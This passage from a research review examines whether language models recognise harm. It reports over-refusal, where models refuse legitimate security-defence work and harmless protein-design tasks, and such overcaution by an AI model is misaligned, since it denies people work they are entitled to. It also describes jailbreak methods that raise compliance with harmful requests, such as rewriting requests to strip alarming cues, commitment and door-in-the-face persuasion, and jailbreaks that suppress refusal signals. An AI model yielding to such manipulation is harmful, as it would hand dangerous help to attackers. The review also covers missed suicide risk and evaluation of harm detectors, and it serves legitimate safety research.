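| Indirect to blunt, from harmful requests | 91% | 100% |
| The same, with its harm component removed | 57% | 85% |
| Indirect to blunt, from harmless requests | 70% | 96% |

The last row directly tests for cue reading, since Karne computed that direction from 450 ordinary prompts with no harmful content. It worked almost as well as the direction from harmful requests. It also raised the guard's harm reading by 3.8 standard deviations, compared with 3.3 for the harmful version. In this guard, at least, the direction that researchers would call harmfulness mixes harm with bluntness.

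Even so, Qwen3Guard does not respond to bluntness alone. It flagged just 0.4% of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words, so those words rarely triggered it when the request was clearly innocent. Content and bluntness may both add to the guard's score, with many indirect harmful requests falling below the threshold until something makes them blunter. Cue reading would then be only part of the explanation.

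The steering result comes from one guard and one method of finding directions, and Karne notes that the guard may hold information about harm elsewhere in its activations. Like the guard's, Gemma's harm reading fell when the wording changed, but nobody has shown that adding bluntness to Gemma's activations would restore its refusals.

### Taking the alarming words out of test sets

Golchin and Wetter (2026) work at Labelbox, a company that supplies training data. In *Intent Laundering*, they argue that AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used collections of harmful requests, are full of "triggering cues", meaning words and phrases with openly negative connotations. Few real attackers would write this way, naming their crime and saying they do not want to get caught.

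AdvBench is also repetitive. Golchin and Wetter counted a request as unique if its similarity to every other request was below a set threshold. By that measure, about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. A model that has learned to refuse a few stock phrasings could therefore do very well on AdvBench.

To see how much the cues matter, they had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests to remove the cues while keeping the intent and all relevant details. They removed near-duplicates first and then tested ten models. An attack with a rewritten request counted as successful only if a judge model rated the reply both unsafe and practical to use. When an attack failed, the rewriter could try again, using its failed versions as feedback.

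| Test set | Success, original wording | Success, first rewrite | Success, after further rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (207 requests) | 4% | 88% | 96% |
| HarmBench (200 requests) | 11% | 79% | 92% |
| StrongREJECT (288 requests) | 4% | 88% | 98% |

These figures are averages over the ten models, but models with a reputation for caution also showed large increases. On AdvBench, the first rewrite raised the figure from 2% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Pro. Golchin and Wetter designed the method using only AdvBench and HarmBench, so the result on StrongREJECT suggests that the method does not depend on quirks of those two sets.

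They conclude that refusals depend largely on the cues. The experiment does not quite establish this, because the rewriting can change the setting as well as the vocabulary, replacing real groups and institutions with stand-ins in a game or a story. Fictional settings can weaken refusal even when the alarming words remain, so the setting may account for some of the rise in compliance. Testing the original words in the fictional setting would show how much.

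Karne's figures are some evidence that the setting contributes. Gemma answered 53% of his indirect requests even with eight attempts at each, well below the 79% to 88% that Golchin and Wetter report for a first rewrite. The models and rewriting methods differ, so the comparison is loose. But both experiments show that a low success rate on a test set's original wording is a poor guide to how a model will treat the same requests in other words.

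Golchin and Wetter also suspect that developers' private tests and training data rely on similar cues. Their evidence is indirect. A method based entirely on public test sets worked on models from many developers, who had rated them reasonably safe in their own tests.

### Persuasion, and changes in what is asked

Later work on persuasion has tested principles from social psychology rather than paraphrases. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* describes the largest such experiment, in which Meincke and colleagues (2026) ran 126,000 conversations. On average, seven principles of influence raised compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3%. The strongest was commitment, in which the model first agrees to a smaller request. With commitment, the share of requests that Gemini 3 Flash did not refuse rose from 26.2% to 86.1%, but the share for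 Claude Haiku 4.5 rose by only 15.9 percentage points.

When a model complies after a persuasive appeal, its behaviour alone can't confirm that it recognised the harm, even if the harmful request is still plainly stated. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that the harm reading often stays high under jailbreaks that wrap a request in other text, but that persuasive rewording can lower it.

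*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tests a technique in which the user makes a large request, is refused and then makes a smaller one. The wording of the smaller request was always the same. Claude Opus 5 granted it 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. The requests asked for a critical opinion about institutions and were not dangerous, so the results are weak evidence about recognising harm. But they show that a model's willingness to comply can rise or fall a great deal even when the wording of the request stays the same.

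The same paper has another result that is more relevant to rewording tests. It took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that a model refused on some attempts and answered on others. None came from the test sets of harmful requests. Rewriting them to ask for an explanation of the same topic ended the refusals in 263 cases. If rewriting had made no difference, about 29 would have passed the same test by chance.

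Here the topic stayed the same and the thing requested changed, so the models were not refusing because of the topic alone. This rules out the simplest form of cue reading, but not other kinds, because an explanation may also sound less alarming than a set of instructions. The result also shows why the checks on intent in Karne's experiment matter. If a rewrite asked for an explanation instead of instructions, a model could have good reason to stop refusing.

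### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

If models rely on cues in the wording, they should also refuse harmless requests that contain those cues. XSTest, introduced in 2023, has 250 harmless prompts whose wording overlaps with that of unsafe ones. OR-Bench later extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. Its main finding, cited in *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), was that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. This is what one would expect if the models differed mainly in their threshold for refusing.

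*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* gives refusal rates for six models as of August 2026. The first three rows of the table are sets of harmless prompts, and the last row is a set of harmful prompts. The rates include only refusals that the model itself wrote.

| Test set | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
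|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 6.2% | 32.8% | 9.9% | 25.9% | 19.3% | 7.0% |
| FalseReject | 15.7% | 45.2% | 26.3% | 36.7% | 27.1% | 15.2% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful) | 80.8% | 97.8% | 82.1% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 94.9% |

Opus 5 looks more permissive here than it is in use, because its input classifier also blocked 13.0% of FalseReject and 16.3% of StrongREJECT.

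These models now rarely refuse the plainly innocent questions in XSTest that contain an alarming word. This suggests that they have mostly stopped refusing because of a single word, at least for examples like those in this well-known public test. Newer test sets use harmless requests that more closely resemble harmful ones, and several models still refuse a quarter or more of them.

The two kinds of error are also less closely linked than the OR-Bench correlation might suggest. Haiku 4.5 refused 97.8% of StrongREJECT and 32.8% of OR-Bench-Hard, while Gemini 3 Flash refused 94.9% and 7.0%. Flash's refusal rate was about three percentage points lower on harmful requests, but it made nearly four fifths fewer false refusals. These rates give a *d′* of about 2.5 for Haiku and 3.1 for Flash, so the models differ in how well they separate the two sets as well as in how readily they refuse.

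Prompts like these are rare in everyday use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat. Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of those refusals may have been justified, because the sample could still contain harmful prompts. Over-refusal mainly affects people whose legitimate work sounds like wrongdoing.

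### Refusing people with legitimate work

Computer security is the clearest example, because defenders and attackers talk about the same things. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests that students made to chatbots while defending live systems in a US college competition. The 2024 models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with rates of 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. They most often refused to help with strengthening a system against attack (43.8%) and analysing malicious software (34.3%), and never refused to help with reading logs.

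Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. Campbell and colleagues sorted real messages by vocabulary and did not write matched pairs, though they describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning. Someone analysing malicious software is more likely to use those words and is also asking for something more sensitive, so some of the gap may reflect the task rather than the wording.

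Their other analysis suggests that the models were not simply matching keywords. A classifier given only two features, whether a request contained attack vocabulary and whether it claimed authorisation, predicted refusals poorly, with an AUROC of 0.572. A classifier using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's overall meaning, reached 0.827. Embeddings contain far more information than two yes-or-no features, so they were bound to do better, but the size of the gap suggests that the models were responding to a general resemblance to attack requests.

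Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. Rephrasing to remove the claim cut the first figure to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues appear to have rephrased only the requests that the models had refused, so part of this drop could have come from asking a second time. They suggest that models may associate such claims with jailbreaks, which often include false ones. If so, the models have learned a cue that works against honest users. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that models were somewhat more willing to help when a request described an attack already in progress, but that attack vocabulary cancelled this effect.

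A stated purpose can also have no effect. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* compared versions of 100 requests that differed only in who would benefit. Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the versions that would help other people and 76.5% of the self-serving ones, a difference well within the range expected by chance.

Pattison and colleagues found that models refused even when they had noticed a good reason to help. In the test requests, users wanted help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose them. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4% of these requests, although their replies engaged with what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases. This is roughly the reverse of recognition without action, because the model refuses even though its written judgment favours helping.

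The tests described so far vary the wording or the stated purpose. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the task fixed and varies the danger. Each of its 47 sets has three versions of one protein-design task. The first concerns an ordinary human protein, the second a protein from a high-risk pathogen, and the third a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. A model that recognises risk should treat the three differently.

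| Model | Refused, human protein | Refused, high-risk pathogen | Refused, toxin or regulated organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |

Kimi refused almost every request, so it seems to have reacted to the type of task regardless of the protein. Grok separated the harmless requests from the risky ones better than the other 18 models tested. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many of the harmless requests as Opus 4.6, but no more of the most dangerous ones, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of those.

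Grok's result fits a model that recognises risk, but it also fits one that responds to cues more selectively. The riskier requests name a pathogen or a toxin, so a model could tell them apart by the name alone. The figures also describe each service as a whole, including any filters around the model. Weidener and colleagues found the same reason, a safety policy, behind 99.8% of refusals from Anthropic's models, which they think points to a small number of standard refusals rather than a separate judgment about each request.

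## Tests with veiled signs of distress

A model can fail a person in danger even when nothing in their request calls for refusal. The person may only hint at the danger while asking for help with something else. These tests check whether the model changes its behaviour in response to such hints.

Chatbots respond fairly reliably when people state the danger openly, but less reliably when they only imply it. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a scripted user opened each conversation by explicitly expressing suicidal thoughts, and sent further messages of the same severity if the reply did not refer them to outside help. Every conversation produced a referral. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately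 to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones.

### A factual question after bad news

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, tested models with ten short messages, two for each of five psychiatric symptoms. In one message, the user says they have just lost their job, then asks a seemingly factual question whose answer could help someone plan a suicide. A reply counted as appropriate only if it withheld the facts.

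Models responded appropriately to messages implying suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time. For delusions, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B did so only about 45% of the time. Sixteen human therapists averaged 93% across all the symptoms. Five commercial therapy chatbots averaged about 50%, based on only ten replies from each. The general-purpose models also had a system prompt that summarised good clinical practice, which gave them an advantage.

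GPT-4o seems to have failed in different ways in two of its replies to the job-loss message. In one, it sympathised about the job and then supplied the facts the user asked for. It apparently did not connect the two halves of the message, and so missed the risk. In the other, which followed part of a real therapy transcript, it advised the user to contact a mental health professional and then supplied the facts. This suggests that it recognised the risk but still answered, although the transcript may have prompted the advice.

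The test had only two messages per symptom, so the percentages are weak evidence about suicidal hints in general. Every message indicated a symptom, so the test can't show whether a model that withheld the facts would also withhold them from someone with an ordinary reason to ask.

Stronger models probably failed for some reason other than an inability to recognise a good reply. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) describes a test in which models judged possible replies by clinicians to patients in 24 scenarios. ChatGPT scored about as well as master's-level counsellors, and Claude scored higher. But the patients in these scenarios were already showing suicidal thoughts, so the models did not have to detect veiled signs of distress.

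### Questions at graded levels of risk

McBain and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with clinicians across five levels of risk. They took 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated, sent each one 100 times to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and recorded whether each reply answered the question directly. 404 Media gives the example of a question about suicide statistics, where a reply counted as direct if it gave the figure and indirect if it declined to.

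According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review by Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), the three chatbots agreed with clinicians on questions of very low and very high risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and none of the three directly answered a very-high-risk one. For questions at the risk levels in between, the odds of a direct answer did not differ significantly from those for very-low-risk questions.

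Directness is a poor measure of safety for medium-risk questions, so this pattern may not mean that the models recognised only the most obvious danger. One medium-risk question, quoted in FOX 29's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*, came from someone who said they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice. A direct answer could be what that person needs.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 directly answered all the very-low-risk questions, about nine in ten low-risk ones and between 62% and 69% of medium-risk ones. On the five high-risk questions, GPT-5 answered directly 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%. The models almost never gave direct answers at the highest risk level, except for one question that GPT-5.1 answered directly 81% of the time.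 GPT-5 answered directly less often at each step up in risk, but GPT-5.1 did so more often on high-risk questions than on medium-risk ones, so newer models do not reliably follow the clinicians' scale, at least on this small set of questions.

### The same signs, together or spread out

Some signs become worrying only in combination. A bad night's sleep means little by itself, but more if the person has also stopped eating and seeing friends. Peart and colleagues worked with three community mental health support workers to test whether models combine such signs.

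They wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, at three levels of severity. In each, a user asks for help with everyday tasks such as replying to a friend and working out a budget. The user also mentions five signs of distress, either all in the last of 21 messages or one at a time over the conversation. A judge model rated the reply to the last message on a five-step scale, from no acknowledgement of the distress to putting the user's safety before the task. Two of the support workers had independently set the minimum acceptable step for each scenario.

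| Model | Suggested some support, signs together | Suggested some support, signs spread out | Met the workers' standard, signs together | Met the workers' standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 91% | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 71% | 59% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 100% | 68% | 39% | 6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 31% | 41% | 3% |
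| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 57% | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost the same response whether or not the signs were spread out. Only one lowered an expectation, and only in one scenario. The models' replies were still weaker for spread-out signs when Peart and colleagues used identical wording in both versions, so rewording can't explain the difference.

The models again failed in different ways. Grok ignored the distress entirely in 57% of conversations where the signs were spread out, compared with 1% where they came together, which suggests that it often failed to recognise the spread-out signs. GPT-5.5 usually suggested some support, but rarely as firmly as the workers wanted. It may have recognised the whole pattern and still put the user's task first, or it may have responded only to the last remark. Peart and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published rules give more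 weight to users' explicit requests than Anthropic's do, but they cannot show that this caused the difference.

The scoring may exaggerate the effect because the judge saw only the final exchange, at message 21, and a model that had already suggested support after an earlier remark might not suggest it again. The tests also ran without written reasoning and without the consumer products' system prompts and classifiers.

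Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, tested the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao on eight scripted conversations in which a user's risk of suicide rose over five messages. Experts had set the message by which a chatbot should direct the user to real-world help. The chatbots met this deadline in 12 of 24 ordinary conversations, and in 21 of 24 when a single prompt listed everything the user had written so far and told the model to consider all of it.

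The instruction probably contributed to this average improvement, and the chatbots differed widely. Doubao did far worse in ordinary conversations, while ChatGPT did slightly better in them. Still, the result suggests that some chatbots can recognise a pattern when prompted to look for one but miss it in conversation.

Liu and colleagues also scored recognition separately from urgency in the last three replies of each conversation. In the ordinary format, 21 of 72 replies did not explicitly recognise a risk of suicide, and 24 were less urgent than the experts required. These numbers fell to 11 and 13 with the combined prompt, and rose to 25 and 28 when the model saw only the latest message. The two failures rose and fell together, as we would expect if the model responded with too little urgency because it missed the risk, but the totals do not show whether both occurred in the same replies.

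### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The model might suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned intent, then give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. The model recognised the danger at first, so a failure to recognise it can't fully explain the later answer unless that recognition faded as the conversation grew. OpenAI also reported that some content had gone unblocked because a classifier underestimated its severity.

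OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be roughly 1.35 million of the 900 million weekly users the company reported the following February. Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent appeared in an estimated 0.05% of messages. OpenAI warned that these estimates could change materially, because small differences in measurement have large effects when these signs are so rare.

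An updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's rules in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the 9% failure rate is not an estimate for everyday use. OpenAI also reported reliability above 95% in long conversations. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which makes small improvements hard to interpret.

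OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further update, made in May 2026. The company trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a conversation and added short, temporary safety notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation to another. It reported a 50% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases in long conversations, and 39% across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant. Without the starting rates, these percentages do not show how often the model still fails. The update also focused on acute danger, whereas each sign that Peart and colleagues used was meant to fall short of a crisis on its own.

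### What lawsuits can show

On August 26, 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI for wrongful death. According to FOX 29, they allege that ChatGPT guided their son in planning and carrying out his suicide. Other families have sued OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbot characters. Peart and colleagues report that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several cases over teenagers' suicides.

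By February 2026, a court had brought together several cases about ChatGPT and mental health in one California proceeding. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), arguing that initial filings often leave out important circumstances.

Evidence from one case could establish what a chatbot wrote and whether it ever acknowledged the danger. A full conversation might help to show whether the chatbot missed the danger or recognised it and failed to act, which a few quoted messages cannot do. But one case can't establish how often such failures happen, and a bad response does not by itself show that the chatbot caused a death. If the case is settled, even the allegations about the conversation remain untested.

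### Crisis messages for people who are not in crisis

A model can also mistake a harmless question for a dangerous one, or withhold ordinary information because the subject is suicide. Of the three chatbots McBain tested, Gemini was the least likely to answer and declined even questions about basic medical statistics, as Coast Reporter noted. Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs four of the six people who wrote *Beyond Simulations*, directly answered none of the high-risk questions and only 5% of the very-low-risk ones.

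Liu and colleagues included four control conversations in which the user was severely distressed but not suicidal. The chatbots wrongly identified a suicide risk in 12% of replies when they saw only the latest message, 18% in ordinary conversations and 22% with the combined prompt. They correctly recognised real risk in 65%, 71% and 85%, respectively, of the replies scored for it. These rates give a *d′* of about 1.6, 1.5 and 1.8. Much of the apparent gain from the combined prompt therefore came from a lower threshold for identifying risk, though the prompt may also have made the chatbots slightly better at telling the two kinds of distress apart. Four control conversations are too few to measure that improvement well.

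Stamatis and colleagues searched 20,000 real conversations with Ash for suicide or self-harm risk that its safeguards had missed. A judge model flagged 800 conversations for possible risk, and Ash's safety classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and found risk in only 80. The remaining 264 were false alarms, but the judge's flags went to researchers and did not trigger messages to users.

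Ash offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations that its classifier missed. In one, a user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The classifier missed later messages written only in the code, but Ash decoded them and offered help. The clinicians did not review conversations that neither the judge nor the classifier had flagged, so Ash may have missed other cases.

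Reading each message separately can contribute to both kinds of error. *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* gives the example of someone who describes self-harm as the only way to stop their thoughts, then gradually turns towards other ways of coping. A filter that reads this way might react to the description even though the conversation is going well. It might also miss a conversation that slowly gets worse without any single alarming message.

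### When the right response is a question

When a sign of distress is uncertain, both refusing and simply answering rest on a guess about whether the person is a danger to themselves. A direct, kind question about how the person is doing can bring out information that the first message did not contain, and the reply may help to tell people in danger from people who are safe. Lowering the threshold for sending crisis messages would interrupt more people who are safe.

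Some clinical systems already use this approach. Sona, a mental health chatbot described in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, has instructions to ask a direct safety question when indirect signs such as hopelessness and social withdrawal appear together. In the test by Liu and colleagues, experts wanted a direct question in the third and fourth replies, after the first meaningful sign of risk. The chatbots asked one in 56% of those replies in ordinary conversations and in 73% with the combined prompt. By the fifth message the danger was acute, and a question alone was no longer enough.

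Scoring replies as either safe or unsafe can hide the value of asking a question. One of Moore's test messages came from a user who believed they were dead. All the models asked the user to say more, but none said that the user was alive, so all failed. That may be the right verdict for a delusion, which a therapist should not appear to accept, but the same rule would also fail a sensible first question about an ambiguous remark. Peart and colleagues gave credit for a caring question, as a gentle form of support. But the user's messages in their test, and in the test by Liu and colleagues, were fixed in advance, so a model that asked the right question never received an answer to it.

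## What probes read in a model's internal states

A reply rarely shows whether the model recognised the danger in a message. Probes give more direct evidence, but only if they detect the model's judgment of the request rather than its plan for the reply or features of the wording.

### Two places to read

Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after a user's message to mark the end of the message and the start of the reply. The model's activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so they can first reflect the whole request at its last token. The model produces the first word of its reply at the last of the fixed tokens, so a decision to refuse should be visible in the activations there.

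*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compares the activations at these two places in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models, using requests without jailbreaks. It starts with two groups, the harmful requests that a model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. Harm and refusal go together in these groups, so the model's mistakes are needed to tell which one the activations reflect. When the model answers a harmful request, the activations should resemble those for other harmful requests if they reflect harm, and those for other answered requests if they reflect the coming reply.

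At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered tended to be closer to the harmful group, and harmless requests that it refused tended to be closer to the harmless group. At the last token before the reply, the pattern reversed. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the request showed grouping by harmfulness in all the models.

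They acknowledge another explanation for the reversal. The activations just before the reply might still reflect harmfulness, if the model had misjudged exactly the requests it handled wrongly. Their main answer is a steering experiment.

The grouping at the last token of the request may also include many requests that the model neither answered nor refused. Mishra and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues sorted these requests by how the model replied with the fixed tokens left out. Models refuse less often without those tokens, but when Mishra and colleagues repeated this step on 18 models, the replies mostly stopped making sense. For Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests counted as answered rose from 39 to 226, while the share of those it really answered fell from 88% to 10%.

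Zhao and colleagues also found that jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal overall. Some did so while leaving the harmfulness signal high, which is consistent with the model recognising harm but not refusing. Chua and colleagues found that jailbreaks can suppress either signal before the reply begins, and that different classes of attack suppress the two in different proportions. These findings suggest that no single explanation covers all jailbreaks.

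### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard, meant to catch harmful requests even when the model is about to answer them. It needs about 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. At every layer ℓ, it stores the average activations for the harmful examples, *μ*ℓ⁺, and for the harmless ones, *μ*ℓ⁻. A new request *x* has activations *h*ℓ(*x*) at its last token, and its score is

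score(*x*) = the average over all layers of [cos(*h*ℓ(*x*), *μ*ℓ⁺) − cos(*h*ℓ(*x*), *μ*ℓ⁻)].

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Latent Guard flags a request if the score is zero or more, which means the request is at least as similar to the harmful average as to the harmless one. For example, if the average cosine were 0.62 for the harmful side and 0.57 for the harmless side, the score would be 0.05 and Latent Guard would flag the request.

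Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the persuasive prompts that had got past Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. This seemed to show that a model's internal representation of harmfulness was better at identifying harmful prompts than a separate classifier built for the purpose.

Much of that difference may come from where Llama Guard 3's threshold is set. Mishra and colleagues found that it flagged only 11% of the persuasive versions of requests it had flagged in plain wording. But it still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well as before. On AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, it beat Latent Guard on persuasive requests in every model they tested, by 0.119 overall.

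### A judgment of the request or a plan to refuse

Mishra and colleagues ran the most thorough test of what these detectors read. They used 15 open models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and Ai2, and 38 detectors that read activations at one of the two places. The detectors included Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and several refusal directions, with different amounts of training data.

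They describe a detector's score for a request as a mixture:

score = *a* × judgment + *b* × plan + noise.

The judgment depends on features of the request, such as its topic and what it asks for. The plan is the model's tendency to refuse the request. If the score mostly reflects the plan, it can't provide an independent check on the model. In that case, a jailbreak that makes the model willing to answer will also lower the score, and a harmless request that the model wrongly refuses will raise it.

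Latent Guard's result can depend on which token it reads. One harmless prompt asked for four synonyms for "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard wrongly flagged it as harmful only at the last token of the request, apparently because of the violent word. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and Latent Guard wrongly flagged it only at the last token before the reply, matching the model's mistaken refusal.

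The sizes of *a* and *b* can't be calculated directly, because the model forms its plan from the same request. Showing that a score predicts refusal isn't enough either, because any model is more likely to refuse requests that look worse. Among harmful requests, Latent Guard's score at the last token of the request had an AUROC of 0.71 for separating those the model refused from those it answered. A simple word-based classifier that didn't use the model's activations reached 0.62 on the same task.

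The cross-model test avoids this problem by using only requests on which two models disagree. For models A and B, let π(A) be the AUROC with which A's score separates the requests that A refused from those that it answered, and define π(B) in the same way. The test statistic is

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1.

Suppose both models produce identical scores, and the requests that A refused score higher than the others 70% of the time. Then π(A) is 0.7. B refused exactly those other requests, so π(B) is 0.3 and Π is 0. If instead, in each model, the requests it refused score higher 70% of the time, π(A) and π(B) are both 0.7 and Π is 0.4. For comparison, Mishra and colleagues calculated the probability that each model would begin its reply with a typical refusal word, which is close to a pure measure of the plan. This measure gave a Π of 0.45 on one test set and 0.49 on the other.

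Latent Guard's Π was 0.04 on the first set and 0.05 on the second at the last token of the request, but 0.23 and 0.42 at the last token before the reply. All 19 detectors that read the last token of the request stayed between 0.05 and 0.15 on the second set, even those built to find refusal. The same refusal directions reached 0.44 to 0.48 just before the reply. The plan also appears only partway through the model, since activations in roughly the first 40% of layers showed little sign of it even just before the reply.

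These results confirm the separation that Zhao and colleagues proposed, on more models and without removing the fixed tokens. They do not establish that the earlier reading is a judgment of harm. The test cannot rule out that the reading reflects a part of the planned response that all the models share, or a shared representation of how alarming the wording is.

### Does the judgment catch what the model misses?

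If a model recognises more harm than it acts on, a detector that reads its judgment should catch harmful requests that the model answers. Mishra and colleagues tested this on 2,248 reworded requests, of which 1,712 were harmful. Some of the harmful requests had surface changes such as slang or misspellings, some added a persuasive justification, and the rest were placed inside a jailbreak. The harmless requests either were placed inside similar jailbreaks or contained one or two words that sounded violent or criminal.

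The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For a fair comparison, each detector was set to flag exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

| Detector | Training examples of each kind | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | – | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, last token of the request | 100 | 0.62 | 22.5% |
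| Latent Guard, last token before the reply | 100 | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, last token of the request | 2,000 | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Text classifier using word frequencies | 2,000 | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Text classifier using embeddings | 2,000 | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | 0.81 | 39.5% |

The original Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful requests, fewer than the model refused. It did clearly worse than the refusals in 13 models and clearly better in none. With 20 times as many examples, a linear probe matched the model's refusals, but so did a classifier that used only embeddings of the text.

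On unaltered requests like those in the training data, every activation detector scored an AUROC of at least 0.998. The word-frequency classifier scored 0.96 to 0.98, so a detector can score nearly perfectly on such requests using little more than vocabulary.

Persuasion caused the most persistent drop in detection. Adding a persuasive justification to the requests lowered Latent Guard's AUROC by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the model, and more training data did not fix this. In one case, Gemma-3-12B answered a request about fabricating invoices that was presented as fraud prevention. Latent Guard, the linear probe and Llama Guard 3 all failed to flag the request.

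The models refused only 5% of persuasive requests, while some detectors reading the last token of the request caught up to 26%. The models refused 65% of requests with surface changes, and most of those detectors caught fewer. The overall comparison therefore depends on the mix of requests, and a set of only persuasive ones would favour the detectors.

### Why the later reading does better

When read just before the reply, Latent Guard caught 44% of the harmful requests and clearly outperformed the model's own refusals in 12 of the 15 models. The typical improvement within a model was about 7 percentage points. At that position, the score tracks how the model is about to respond, so the improvement may not be evidence of the hidden recognition that Zhao and colleagues were looking for.

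Several results suggest that the detector is just a finer measure of that plan. Refusal directions did about as well, catching 40% to 45%. At this position, a linear probe trained on 100 examples of each kind, labelled for harm, beat the model's refusals by 8 points, but with 2,000 of each it fell 2.5 points behind. The extra examples should have helped if the useful signal were a judgment of harm. Across all 38 detectors, those that clearly beat the refusals had a Π of at least 0.25, and none with a Π of 0.18 or less did so consistently.

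A finer measure of the plan can be more informative than a count of refusals because a model may come close to refusing without doing so. The count can also be wrong. Mishra and colleagues recorded a refusal only when the reply contained a phrase from a fixed list. An outside language model reviewed 135 replies to harmful requests that this rule had labelled as answers, and judged that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others gave partial or sanitised help, or refused in words not on the list. For instance, when asked for statistics supporting a stereotype, Qwen3-8B replied that no credible evidence supports it.

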